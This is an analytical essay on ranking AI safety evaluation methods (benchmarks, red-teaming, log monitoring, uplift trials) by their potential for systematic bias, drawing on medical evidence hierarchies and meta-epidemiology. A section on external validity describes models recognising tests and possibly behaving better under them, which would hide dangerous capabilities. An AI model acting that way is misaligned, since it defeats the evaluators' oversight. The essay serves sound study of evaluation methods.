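# Ranking AI safety evaluation methods by their susceptibility to systematic bias

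## Evidence hierarchies and the ways AI systems are tested

Companies that build AI systems test their safety by scoring a model on a fixed set of prompts (a benchmark), having people attack it (red-teaming), and, after release, reading logs of what it writes for real users. The results sometimes conflict, and anyone making a decision about the model then has to judge which to believe. Medicine has had the same problem for much longer, since laboratory work, case reports, population studies and clinical trials sometimes support different conclusions about the same drug. Its best-known answer is the evidence hierarchy, a ranking of research methods in which a randomised trial counts for more than a case report. Anyone applying that idea to AI first has to settle what is being ranked and by what measure.

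OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, contains a small disagreement of this kind. On a benchmark of difficult conversations about sexual content, the new flagship GPT-5.6 Sol replied acceptably in 94.8% of cases, against 94.4% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, which is a tiny improvement or no change. OpenAI also took users' real conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each, had Sol and, for comparison, GPT-5.5 write new ones, and graded the results automatically. The forecast share of replies that break the sexual-content policy rose from 0.05% for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for Sol. The rise was statistically significant by OpenAI's test, though the test was lenient (a 10% threshold, with no correction for the number of categories checked).

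Both results can be right, because OpenAI built the benchmark from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on such cases do not represent ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy on about 18% of the hard prompts, while OpenAI expected it to do so in about 0.056% of turns in representative conversations, a rate about three hundred times lower.

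Red-teaming produces yet another kind of result. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had human experts and outside testers look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), and used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. Such a search mainly produces a list of vulnerabilities to fix, which is hard to compare with percentages such as 94.8% or 0.07%.

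In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, industry participants described making consequential decisions using internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. They may prefer this evidence because it contains less error, or just because it concerns their company's own product.

### Stegenga's definition

In *Down with the Hierarchies*, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga (2013) defined an evidence hierarchy as a ranking of kinds of methods by their potential to suffer from systematic bias. Stegenga was writing about medicine, and concluded that medical science should stop using evidence hierarchies, including the newest and most sophisticated ones. The definition is still useful because it is narrow enough to check a proposed ranking against.

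A ranking gives only the order of the methods. For example, a ranking that places randomised trials above red-teaming does not show how far apart the two are.

The ranking covers kinds of method rather than individual studies. Red-teaming is a kind of method, whereas one team's two-week exercise on one model is an individual study (philosophers call these the type and the token). The difference matters because a method can be sound in principle while many of the studies done under its name are poor.

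"Potential" refers to how exposed a design is to error, not how much error a given study turned out to contain. Polling volunteers is a risky way to find out what a population thinks, even if a particular poll happens to match the whole population.

Systematic bias is error that pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such translations do not break OpenAI's policies, so the scoring had penalised acceptable replies. Using ten times as many prompts of the same mix, marked the same way, would have made the score more precise without correcting this error.

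Random error comes from chance in sampling and shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a model fails on 5% of all prompts of some type. An estimate from 100 of those prompts will usually fall between 1% and 9%, and an estimate from 10,000 will usually fall between 4.6% and 5.4%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) builds on earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. It faults previous critiques of red-teaming for not working out where more data would close the gap in the evidence and where it would not. Under Stegenga's definition, only the part of that gap that more data cannot close affects a method's rank.

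Stegenga adds that the usual rankings are based on internal validity, meaning freedom from systematic error within the test setting. An AI test loses internal validity if its questions were in the model's training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a guide to AI safety evaluations that the score then goes up without a matching gain in what the model can do.

External validity is how well a test result carries over to the setting of interest. For AI systems, a particular worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled nearly 100% of the material from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even an internally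 valid test will overstate how well it behaves after release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from deployment more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A hierarchy based only on internal validity does not account for this problem.

### The Oxford levels and the case for randomisation

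Stegenga's specimen of a hierarchy is a condensed version of the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence (March 2009)*. These are its levels for studies of treatment:

| Level | Evidence | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Systematic review of randomised controlled trials, with consistent results | Reviewers gather and assess all the trials on one question |
| 1b | Individual randomised trial with a narrow confidence interval | Chance decides who gets the treatment |
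| 1c | "All or none" | All patients died before the treatment existed and some now survive, or some died before and none do now |
| 2a | Systematic review of cohort studies, with consistent results | As 1a, for cohort studies |
| 2b | Individual cohort study, or low-quality randomised trial | Researchers follow people who did and did not get the treatment, without assigning it |
| 2c | "Outcomes" research; ecological studies | Researchers compare routine results, or whole populations |
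| 3a | Systematic review of case-control studies, with consistent results | As 1a, for case-control studies |
| 3b | Individual case-control study | Researchers start from people with and without an outcome and look back for causes |
| 4 | Case series; poor cohort and case-control studies | Doctors report on a run of patients, usually with no comparison group |
| 5 | Expert opinion with no explicit appraisal of the evidence, or opinion that rests on physiology, laboratory work or basic theory | An expert reasons from general knowledge |

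Randomised trials rank high in evidence hierarchies because randomisation deals with selection bias. When doctors and patients choose who takes a drug, those who take it may be younger or less ill than those who do not, and this may explain a difference in recovery. When patients are assigned at random, their characteristics do not affect which group they join.

Stegenga takes a stricter version of the argument from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Let C be the treatment, E recovery, p(E | C) the probability of recovery in the treated group, and p(E | not-C) the probability in the comparison group. If the two groups are alike in every other cause of recovery, then, on a probabilistic theory of causation and with some strong assumptions about the trial, p(E | C) > p(E | not-C) logically implies that C causes E. An ideal randomised trial makes the groups alike in this way, but a cohort study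 doesn't guarantee it, however many people it follows. This is some reason to put ideal trials at the top. In a real trial, however, a single round of randomisation can leave the groups unequal by chance, which Stegenga emphasises later in the paper.

The Oxford table does not fit Stegenga's definition exactly. Level 1b requires a narrow confidence interval, and the width of an interval mostly reflects random error, so the table mixes a measure of sample size into a ranking by bias. The full version also ranks methods separately for treatment, prognosis, diagnosis and other questions. For prognosis, the best evidence is a systematic review of cohort studies that follow patients from an early stage of the disease, which requires no randomisation. An AI ranking may need separate columns too, since how often a model misbehaves and how much it helps a would-be attacker are different questions.

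### Three ways to read a hierarchy

Some randomised trials are dreadful, and some laboratory research is a sound basis for treating patients, so a study's level in an evidence hierarchy doesn't settle whether to trust it. Stegenga knows of nobody who defends what he calls the absolute reading, on which every high-level study is reliable and every low-level study is unreliable.

On the relative categorical reading, a study from a higher level is always more reliable than one from a lower level, other things equal, though it may still not be good. Most of Stegenga's arguments are against this reading, because medical guidance has often taken this form. One textbook's advice to doctors is "if a study wasn't randomised, we suggest that you stop reading it". If randomised trials were ranked above red-teaming for AI, a regulator following this reading would side with the trial whenever the two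 conflicted and were equally well done. It is unclear how often other things are equal between two such different exercises.

On a non-categorical reading of a hierarchy, a study's method sets only its starting level, which can then be raised or lowered. GRADE, a widely used medical grading system, works this way. It rates evidence quality as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. A trial with methodological problems drops one or more levels, and an observational study with especially striking evidence can rise by up to two, so a good observational study can rank above a poor trial. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* also lets users lower a level for faults such as poor study quality, imprecision or inconsistency, and raise it for a large effect. Oxford's 2009 table was stricter, although it already demoted low-quality trials to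 2b. Stegenga regards the non-categorical reading as giving up on hierarchies while keeping the name.

### Four ways of testing an AI system

Researchers have used some kinds of AI test far more than others. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers on AI evaluation into six traditions. It counts 72 papers in benchmarking, 13 in the tradition that includes red-teaming, and 4 in the one that includes randomised trials of people working with AI.

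In a static benchmark, the tester gives the model a fixed set of prompts or tasks, scores each response by a fixed rule, and usually averages the scores. The reasoning is that if every model faces the same conditions, differences in score must come from the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, assembled by the company, and reports the proportion of attacks in which each model refused unsafe help, with a 95% confidence interval.

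In expert red-teaming, skilled people with access to the system pursue a goal, such as getting instructions that the model should withhold. They adapt as they go and record what they tried, what the model did and whether they judged the result harmful, usually without an answer key. This produces a collection of failures, sometimes with a success rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats benchmarks and open-ended red-teaming as serving different purposes, because a benchmark samples a declared distribution of cases, while open-ended red-teaming changes the distribution as testers find new attacks. A success rate from red-teaming also depends on effort. When OpenAI tested Astra against adaptive attackers derived from its red-team exercises, it counted the model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if the model withstood all n. If the attempts were independent, a model that withstands any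 single attempt 99% of the time would withstand a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time.

Field monitoring uses conversation logs, user reports or incident records from real use to produce a failure rate or a list of failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how this works at OpenAI. The researchers drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and had another model grade the final reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. They reported the results as violations per 100,000 turns. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, so the logs cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The GPT-5.6 forecast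 of 0.07% is a hybrid of field monitoring and pre-release testing, because the conversations came from real users but the replies came from a model those users had never used.

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to do a task with or without an AI system, then record how well or how fast each one does it. The result is the difference between the groups. Of the four methods, this one most resembles a clinical trial, with access to the AI in place of the drug. Randomisation serves the same purpose in both, since people who choose to use an AI system may differ in skill from people who do not. In studies of dangerous tasks, participants cannot carry out the actual task, so, as CSET explains, researchers measure a proxy such as the quality of a plan or the time it took to write. Trials with human participants also face ethical constraints and are slow relative to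 the pace of new models, which Burden and colleagues think is partly why there are few of them.

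## What a ranking by bias has to measure

Stegenga's definition leaves open how to quantify bias and how to derive a whole method's "potential" for bias from the bias of individual studies. Either choice can change the ranking.

### Bias as a quantity

The bias of a study is its expected estimate minus the true value of the estimand, the quantity the researchers want to estimate. The expected estimate is the average they would get by repeating the same study many times. If a model gives forbidden medical advice in 0.10% of conversations, and repeated runs of a monitoring study would average 0.15%, the study has a bias of +0.05 percentage points. A single run could still give exactly 0.10% by chance.

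*Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, defines bias in the same way. Reviewers usually cannot know how much bias has affected a particular study, so the chapter uses the phrase "risk of bias" rather than "bias". This is close to Stegenga's "potential".

For rare events, the ratio of the reported rate to the true rate is more useful than the difference between them. An overestimate of 0.05 percentage points hardly matters if the true rate is 20%, but if the true rate is 0.01%, the reported rate is six times the true rate. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio makes overestimates and underestimates comparable. Reporting double the true rate gives +0.69, reporting half of it gives −0.69, and an unbiased study gives zero.

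Two studies can also get different results without either being biased, if they estimate different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the higher rate, the experimenters collected 392 responses to each harmful request, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that response was harmful. For the other method, they optimised the prompt and took a single response. Since a success rate rises with the number of attempts, much of the gap could come from the 392 attempts. Neither rate can be called biased until someone decides which quantity matters.

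Even a single benchmark score can be used to estimate two different things. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the benchmark's questions are unusually easy, a score that is correct for the benchmark can be biased upward as an estimate for the wider population.

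### From one study to a kind of method

Two red-teaming exercises can have quite different biases, and so can two benchmarks. Higgins and colleagues point out that the same design flaw may lead to an overestimate in one trial and an underestimate in another. A kind of method therefore has a distribution of biases across the studies that use it. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues (2018) model medical trials this way in *Between-trial heterogeneity in meta-analyses may be partially explained by reported design characteristics*. In their model, a flawed trial estimates the real effect of the treatment plus a bias of its own. Separate terms represent the average bias and how much that average varies between groups of trials.

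"Potential" then has to mean some summary of the distribution, such as the average size of the bias, the worst case, or the chance that the bias exceeds a tolerance. The choice of summary can determine the ranking. In an invented example, Method A always reports twice the true rate, while Method B reports 1.1 times the true rate in nine studies out of ten and 20 times in the tenth.

| Summary of the bias | Method A | Method B | Better method |
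|---|---|---|---|
| Average logarithmic error | 0.69 | 0.39 | B |
| Average ratio to the truth | 2.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Worst case | 2 times the truth | 20 times the truth | A |
| Chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 | 100% | 10% | B |
| Chance of being wrong by more than a factor of 3 | 0% | 10% | A |

B's average logarithmic error is 0.9 × ln 1.1 + 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.39. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of 20 counts only about four times as much as an error of a factor of 2, so B's one terrible study raises its average less. Without logarithms, A has the lower average error.

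*Objective study validity diagnostics* (Conover, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) measures systematic error in studies based on health records by the average logarithmic error, ignoring its sign. It estimates this average from cases where no true effect is expected, such as a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs on ingrowing nails, and proposes a limit of 0.25, which both A and B would exceed. If the errors centre on zero, systematic error alone gives a method at this limit a 95% chance of producing a relative risk between 0.54 and 1.85 when the true value is 1.

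Which summary to use depends on the decision. A company tracking ordinary policy violations might reasonably prefer B, which is nearly right most of the time. If a single error of a factor of 20 could lead to the release of a dangerous model, A looks safer. A's bias is also constant, which the table doesn't show, so anyone who knows about it can correct for it by dividing by two. Correcting B would require knowing which study is the bad one.

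*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares six ways of checking whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue, and ranks them by their largest net bias on any one catalogue. An AI judge ranks first with 0.075, while the other five range from 0.282 to 0.526. Opposite errors cancel in net bias, so the judge's 24 mistakes, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, shifted the measured rate by only 0.04. That is fine for estimating the overall rate, but not for identifying which recommendations are fake.

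### Pairs that stay unranked

Stegenga writes that a hierarchy is, formally, a partially ordered set. In a partial order, if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z, but some pairs may be unranked. Suppose one method ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every row of the table and better on at least one. A and B are then unranked relative to each other, but a Method C that always reported 1.05 times the truth would rank above both. This partial order helps a regulator who can get C, but not one who has to choose between A and B.

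The catalogue checkers contain a similar pair. The AI judge has the smallest worst-case bias, but a simple word-matching rule does better on the Yelp catalogue, with a net bias of +0.050 against −0.075 for the judge. A ranking that required one method to do better on every catalogue would leave these two unranked. The Oxford table gives every kind of study a level. An equally complete table for AI tests would require choosing one way to summarize bias, and a different choice might change the order.

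### Existence, frequency and effect

Stegenga argues that a hierarchy of evidence that is well justified for one type of hypothesis may be wrong for another. The usual medical hierarchy suits the hypothesis that a treatment works somewhere, typically in a controlled trial. Testing whether the treatment will work for a particular group of patients, or whether it causes harm, may require other evidence. Most trials have participants, outcomes and analyses that make benefits easier to detect and harms harder to detect, and most serious harms become known through observational reports after approval.

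People who test AI systems ask at least three types of question. Each type has its own target quantity and its own reference standard, the best available measure of the truth for judging a method's error.

The existence question is whether a system can produce a given behaviour at all, such as writing usable instructions for a nerve agent. The answer is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0. A verified, reproducible example is a good reference standard for yes, but the only evidence for no is that a determined search failed. The definition of bias still applies. If the behaviour exists and a method finds it in 30% of studies, the expected estimate is 0.3 and the bias is −0.7. Errors are mostly missed behaviours, because testers can check a discovery by reproducing it but have no similar check on a failed search. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from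 most of their criticism, since it does not estimate a rate.

The frequency question is how often a system produces the behaviour in actual use. The target quantity is the share of conversations in which the behaviour occurs, for stated users over a stated period. A suitable reference standard is a large random sample of those conversations, carefully graded by qualified people. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* stresses that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score replies, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample. A red-team success rate of 40% may therefore be accurate for skilled attackers but a very poor estimate for ordinary users.

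The effect question is whether access to the system makes some outcome more likely. The quantity to estimate is the difference between the outcome's probability with access and its probability without. The natural reference standard is a large randomised trial that records the real outcome, but nobody can run such a trial for a biological attack. Using trials as the reference standard also ranks them first by definition, and comparing other methods with them cannot reveal the trials' own bias.

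The three answers can differ completely. Suppose a model explains how to pick a common lock in one conversation in a thousand. The behaviour exists and its frequency is 0.1%, but it may have no effect on burglary if burglars can easily find the same explanation elsewhere.

Measuring one quantity perfectly also doesn't guarantee a good decision about another. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose checking this by grouping candidates with identical test results and seeing whether every candidate in a group calls for the same decision. They tried it on Tox21, a set of toxicity tests on chemicals, by grouping compounds with identical results on seven tests and comparing their results on another. In 97.9% of the groups, some compounds were positive on that other test and some were negative. Their examples come mostly from chemistry and materials science, but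 the same logic applies to using a benchmark score to decide whether to release a model.

### One monitor, biased in both directions

Settling on the frequency question still does not settle the direction of a method's bias. To estimate a frequency, researchers usually need a grader, often another AI model, to mark each reply as a violation or not. The grader's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. If p is the true rate of violations, then on average:

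measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The sensitivity term accounts for violations the grader catches, and the specificity term for false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, derives the formula for medical tests, and Chouldechova and colleagues apply it to attack success rates.

Imagine a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.999. It misses half of all violations and wrongly flags one acceptable reply in a thousand. In 100,000 replies, it would produce these results on average:

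| True rate | True violations | Violations flagged | False alarms | Total flagged | Ratio to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 99 | 599 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 | 10.5 |

The monitor is the same in every row, but it understates the violation rate when violations are common and greatly overstates it when they are rare. The number of false alarms hardly changes as violations become rarer, so false alarms eventually far outnumber correct ones. At a true rate of about 0.2%, false alarms and missed violations cancel out, so the estimated rate is unbiased even though the monitor misses half of all violations.

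Because false alarms and missed cases can cancel out, a better test can give a more biased rate. In an example from the Bristol Vaccine Centre, 10% of people have the disease and the test has a sensitivity of 0.8. The measured rate is unbiased if the specificity is about 0.978. Raising the specificity to 1 would remove every false alarm, but the measured rate would fall to 8%.

The imaginary monitor would also make changes hard to see. In the previous section, OpenAI's forecasts for sexual content were 0.05% for GPT-5.5 and 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those were the true rates, this monitor would report about 0.125% and 0.135%, so a 40% increase would look like an 8% increase. OpenAI's grader may be much better, but at rates this low even a tiny share of false alarms matters.

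Comparisons between models can be wrong even when violations are common. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that attackers can break 50% of the time. A judge is 80% accurate on each, but its mix of misses and false alarms differs between them, so it reports attack success rates of 60% and 46%, making the second system look safer when it is not.

In principle, researchers can undo the error by solving the formula for p:

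p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders. The correction works well if researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, but they usually have to estimate both from a sample with known answers. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

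The problem is worse for rare violations. Suppose researchers know the imaginary monitor's sensitivity exactly, and check 2,000 acceptable replies to estimate its specificity. They should expect two false alarms but could easily see one or three. If the true rate is 0.01%, one false alarm gives a corrected rate of 0.11%, eleven times too high, while three give a rate below zero. Negative rates occur in practice too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the estimate of specificity for one film catalogue rested on three examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader barely distinguishes violations from acceptable replies, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

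The correction also assumes that the error rates in the checked sample apply to the study. They may not if the study includes a new model that phrases its refusals differently, or users who write in another language.

### What a ranking needs

To rank AI safety tests by their potential for bias, researchers would need the following:

- A stated question. It has to specify the behaviour, the users and the period, and whether the researchers care about existence, frequency or effect. For frequency it also needs a range of likely base rates (how common the behaviour really is), since one monitor can err in either direction.

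- A reference standard for that question, with errors as independent as possible from those of the methods under test. This is hard to arrange. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form for labelling items displayed the AI judge's verdict, which pulls the labels towards the judge. Medicine has a similar difficulty with negative controls, the cases where researchers expect no effect. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, researchers cannot test the assumption that a control shares the biases of the comparison they care about.

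- Many paired studies, in which researchers apply both the method and the reference standard to the same system and the same target quantity. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, recommend comparing tests before release with monitoring afterwards. A handful of pairs will not do if bad failures are occasional. Ten studies by Method B have a 35% chance of missing its factor-of-20 error altogether, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Expert judgement is a poor substitute: *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, which typically calls for 50 to 100 negative controls, reports that people tend to severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves.

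- The direction and spread of the errors as well as their average. A method that understates danger leads to different mistakes from one that overstates it, and an average hides the difference between A and B. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* met this problem in medicine in 2009. Using measured biases to adjust trial results required knowing how much bias varied between studies, but researchers had so far reported only average effects.

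- A date. Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers of static benchmarks expect them to become much less useful or obsolete within a few months. Measurements of a method's bias can age in the same way, for instance if newer models recognise tests more often than the models in the paired studies did.

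## How medicine measured the bias of its study designs

Medical researchers have met some of these requirements with meta-epidemiology, a method of studying other studies. They have used it to measure how much particular flaws bias randomised trials, and they have used similar comparisons to see how far the results of observational studies differ from those of trials.

### The ratio of odds ratios

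Researchers collect many meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of all the trials of one treatment for one outcome. They check each trial for some design feature, then compare the trials with and without it within each meta-analysis. These trials tested roughly the same treatment, so a difference between the two groups may come from the feature. The researchers then pool the differences across all the meta-analyses.

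Researchers usually use odds ratios to compare treated and untreated patients. If 20 of 100 treated patients relapse, the odds of relapse are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 untreated patients relapse, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.375. The further the ratio falls below 1, the better the treatment looks.

In *Variation in bias associated with different trial characteristics*, Wood, Egger and colleagues give an example from 21 trials that compared clozapine with other drugs for schizophrenia. The trials differed in allocation concealment, which prevents the people enrolling patients from finding out which group the next patient will join. Without it, a doctor might hold back a very ill patient until the next place is in the group the doctor prefers. The pooled odds ratio was 0.62 in the five trials with adequate concealment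 and 0.41 in the other 16.

ratio of odds ratios = 0.41 / 0.62 = 0.66

A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better in the poorly concealed trials, which here exaggerated the odds ratio by 34%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 1.41, so the difference could easily be due to chance. One meta-analysis is rarely enough to measure a bias, so researchers pool many.

### Flaws in randomised trials

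*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. Trials that inadequately concealed treatment allocation exaggerated odds ratios by 41%, and those that did not describe their concealment properly did so by 30%. Trials that were not double-blind, meaning patients or staff may have known who was getting which treatment, exaggerated odds ratios by 17%.

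An exaggeration of 41% can make a treatment's benefit look nearly three times as big as it is. Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a bad outcome and the treatment's true odds ratio is 0.8, which lowers the risk to about 17%. Poorly concealed trials would give an odds ratio of 0.47 and a risk of about 11%.

Larger collections later found smaller biases. In 2012, Savović and colleagues combined data from seven meta-epidemiological studies. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* reports that, in their data, treatment effects were exaggerated by an average of 11% when the method of randomisation was poor or unclear, 7% when concealment was, and 13% when double-blinding was. For deaths and other objective outcomes, the exaggeration was not statistically significant.

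Blinding should matter more for subjective outcomes than for objective ones, because a doctor who knows which patients got the new drug can be generous when rating their pain, but not when recording whether they died. In Wood and colleagues' data, trials without adequate blinding exaggerated odds ratios by 25% for subjective outcomes and not at all for objective ones. Trials without adequate concealment exaggerated them by 31% for subjective outcomes and 9% for objective ones. This difference surprised the researchers, because a doctor who steers sicker patients into one group should distort every outcome. They suggested that the effects of poor concealment and poor blinding may be harder to separate than people had thought.

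*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) then examined 2,443 trials from 228 new meta-analyses. The average biases were similar to those of 2012, but the contrast between types of outcome mostly disappeared. Lack of blinding was associated with a 17% exaggeration of treatment effects for both subjective outcomes and deaths. The ratings may partly explain why the contrast faded. Many Cochrane reviewers with varying amounts of training had rated these trials, whereas trained methodologists had rated those in the earlier collection. For the method of randomisation, reviewers rated half of the trials "unclear" and only 3% "high risk", and the main analysis combined these two groups.

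Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, examined blinding more carefully. They separated the blinding of patients, staff and outcome assessors, took account of who had reported each outcome, and wrote to some of the trials' authors when the publications were unclear. In 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, they found no average effect of any kind of blinding on estimated treatment effects.

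| Study | Method of randomisation | Concealment | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | not reported | 0.59 if inadequate, 0.70 if unclear | 0.83 |
| Savović and colleagues, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Savović and colleagues, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | not reported | about 0.90 | 0.91 to 1.01, depending on who was blinded |

*Average ratio of odds ratios for trials with each flaw. Below 1 means that flawed trials made treatments look better.*

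I'd be wrong to read the last row as showing that blinding is useless.

The confidence intervals are wide. For blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes, the interval runs from 0.86 to 1.18, which just includes the average that Savović and colleagues found. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that their method may have missed its effect, and they recommend that trials continue to use blinding. A later survey of such studies, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies*, concludes that unblinded assessors substantially inflate subjective outcomes.

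Meta-epidemiology is itself observational, and trials with one flaw tend to have others, so it is hard to tell which flaw caused the bias. When Savović and colleagues adjusted for the other flaws, the estimates of bias for randomisation and concealment shrank to 5% and 4%, with intervals that included zero, while the estimate for blinding hardly changed.

AI tests also vary in how much judgement they require. Checking whether a model chose the right multiple-choice answer is like recording a death, while deciding whether its advice on poisons would really help someone is more like rating pain. Hiding the model's identity from graders probably matters more in the second case.

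### Observational studies against randomised trials

An evidence hierarchy ranks whole study designs. Comparing the results of different designs on the same question tests their bias more directly. A 2014 Cochrane review by Anglemyer and colleagues made this comparison and found no average difference between observational studies and randomised trials. *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024) updated the review. Its main analysis pooled 34 reviews, covering 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies, and divided the trials' result by the observational result. The average ratio was 1.08 (interval 1.01 to 1.15). Outcomes were coded as bad events, so a ratio above 1 means that trials were slightly less favourable to the treatments.

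That gap is about the same size as the average gap between well and poorly concealed trials in the 2017 collection. But Toews and colleagues had low confidence in their average, partly because results varied so much between reviews. In 10 of the 28 reviews they compared by eye, the two designs probably gave effects in opposite directions, although the confidence intervals overlapped in all 28. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that omitting randomisation matters no more than concealing the allocation poorly.

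Some of the disagreement may not be bias. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, which covers 346 clinical questions, notes that the two designs may estimate different quantities even when reviewers pool them. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to remove this problem by designing observational studies to copy particular trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports results for 32 drug trials. For each one, the team wrote a protocol that imitated the trial's patients, treatments, outcome and follow-up, and registered it before running the analysis on US insurance claims. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

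The matching could make a big difference. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events (the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group) was 0.87. The insurance data gave 0.57 before matching, which would have been a very large benefit, and 0.82 after matching.

Across the project, the correlation between trial and database results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the rest, though the team made this division after seeing the results. IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, was one of those the team could not copy closely. The trial gave a ratio of 0.85 and the database 1.13, so the treatment looked helpful in the trial and harmful in the database. Patients in the trial had to stop their existing maintenance treatment when they joined, which may cause a short-term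 rise in bad outcomes. The insurance data could not reproduce this, so at least part of the gap may come from a difference in the question each study addressed.

The team also chose trials that looked feasible to copy, so the agreement may be worse for other trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE, and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results. A correction in July 2026 removed one pair and slightly changed the figures.

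### The average and the spread

In RCT-DUPLICATE, the average difference between trial and database results was only 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, or about 1%. But the 95% range for individual pairs ran from −0.38 to 0.39, so a trial's ratio could be anywhere from about 0.68 to 1.48 times the database's. Ignoring sign, the average difference was about 0.16, or about 17%. Some of this difference is random error rather than bias.

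The errors can also depend on the topic. In Wang, Tang and colleagues' collection, the ratio of emulation to trial averaged 0.97 overall, but 0.76 for blood clots and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes. These opposite differences partly cancel in the overall average. The two topic averages come from only nine and five pairs, respectively.

In nutrition research, *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* compares 54 matched pairs and finds an average ratio of 1.00 between the two designs' effect estimates. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the ratio for a new pair would fall, runs from 0.64 to 1.56. If a cohort study found that a supplement reduced the risk of a disease by 20%, a matching trial might find anything from a 49% reduction to a 25% increase.

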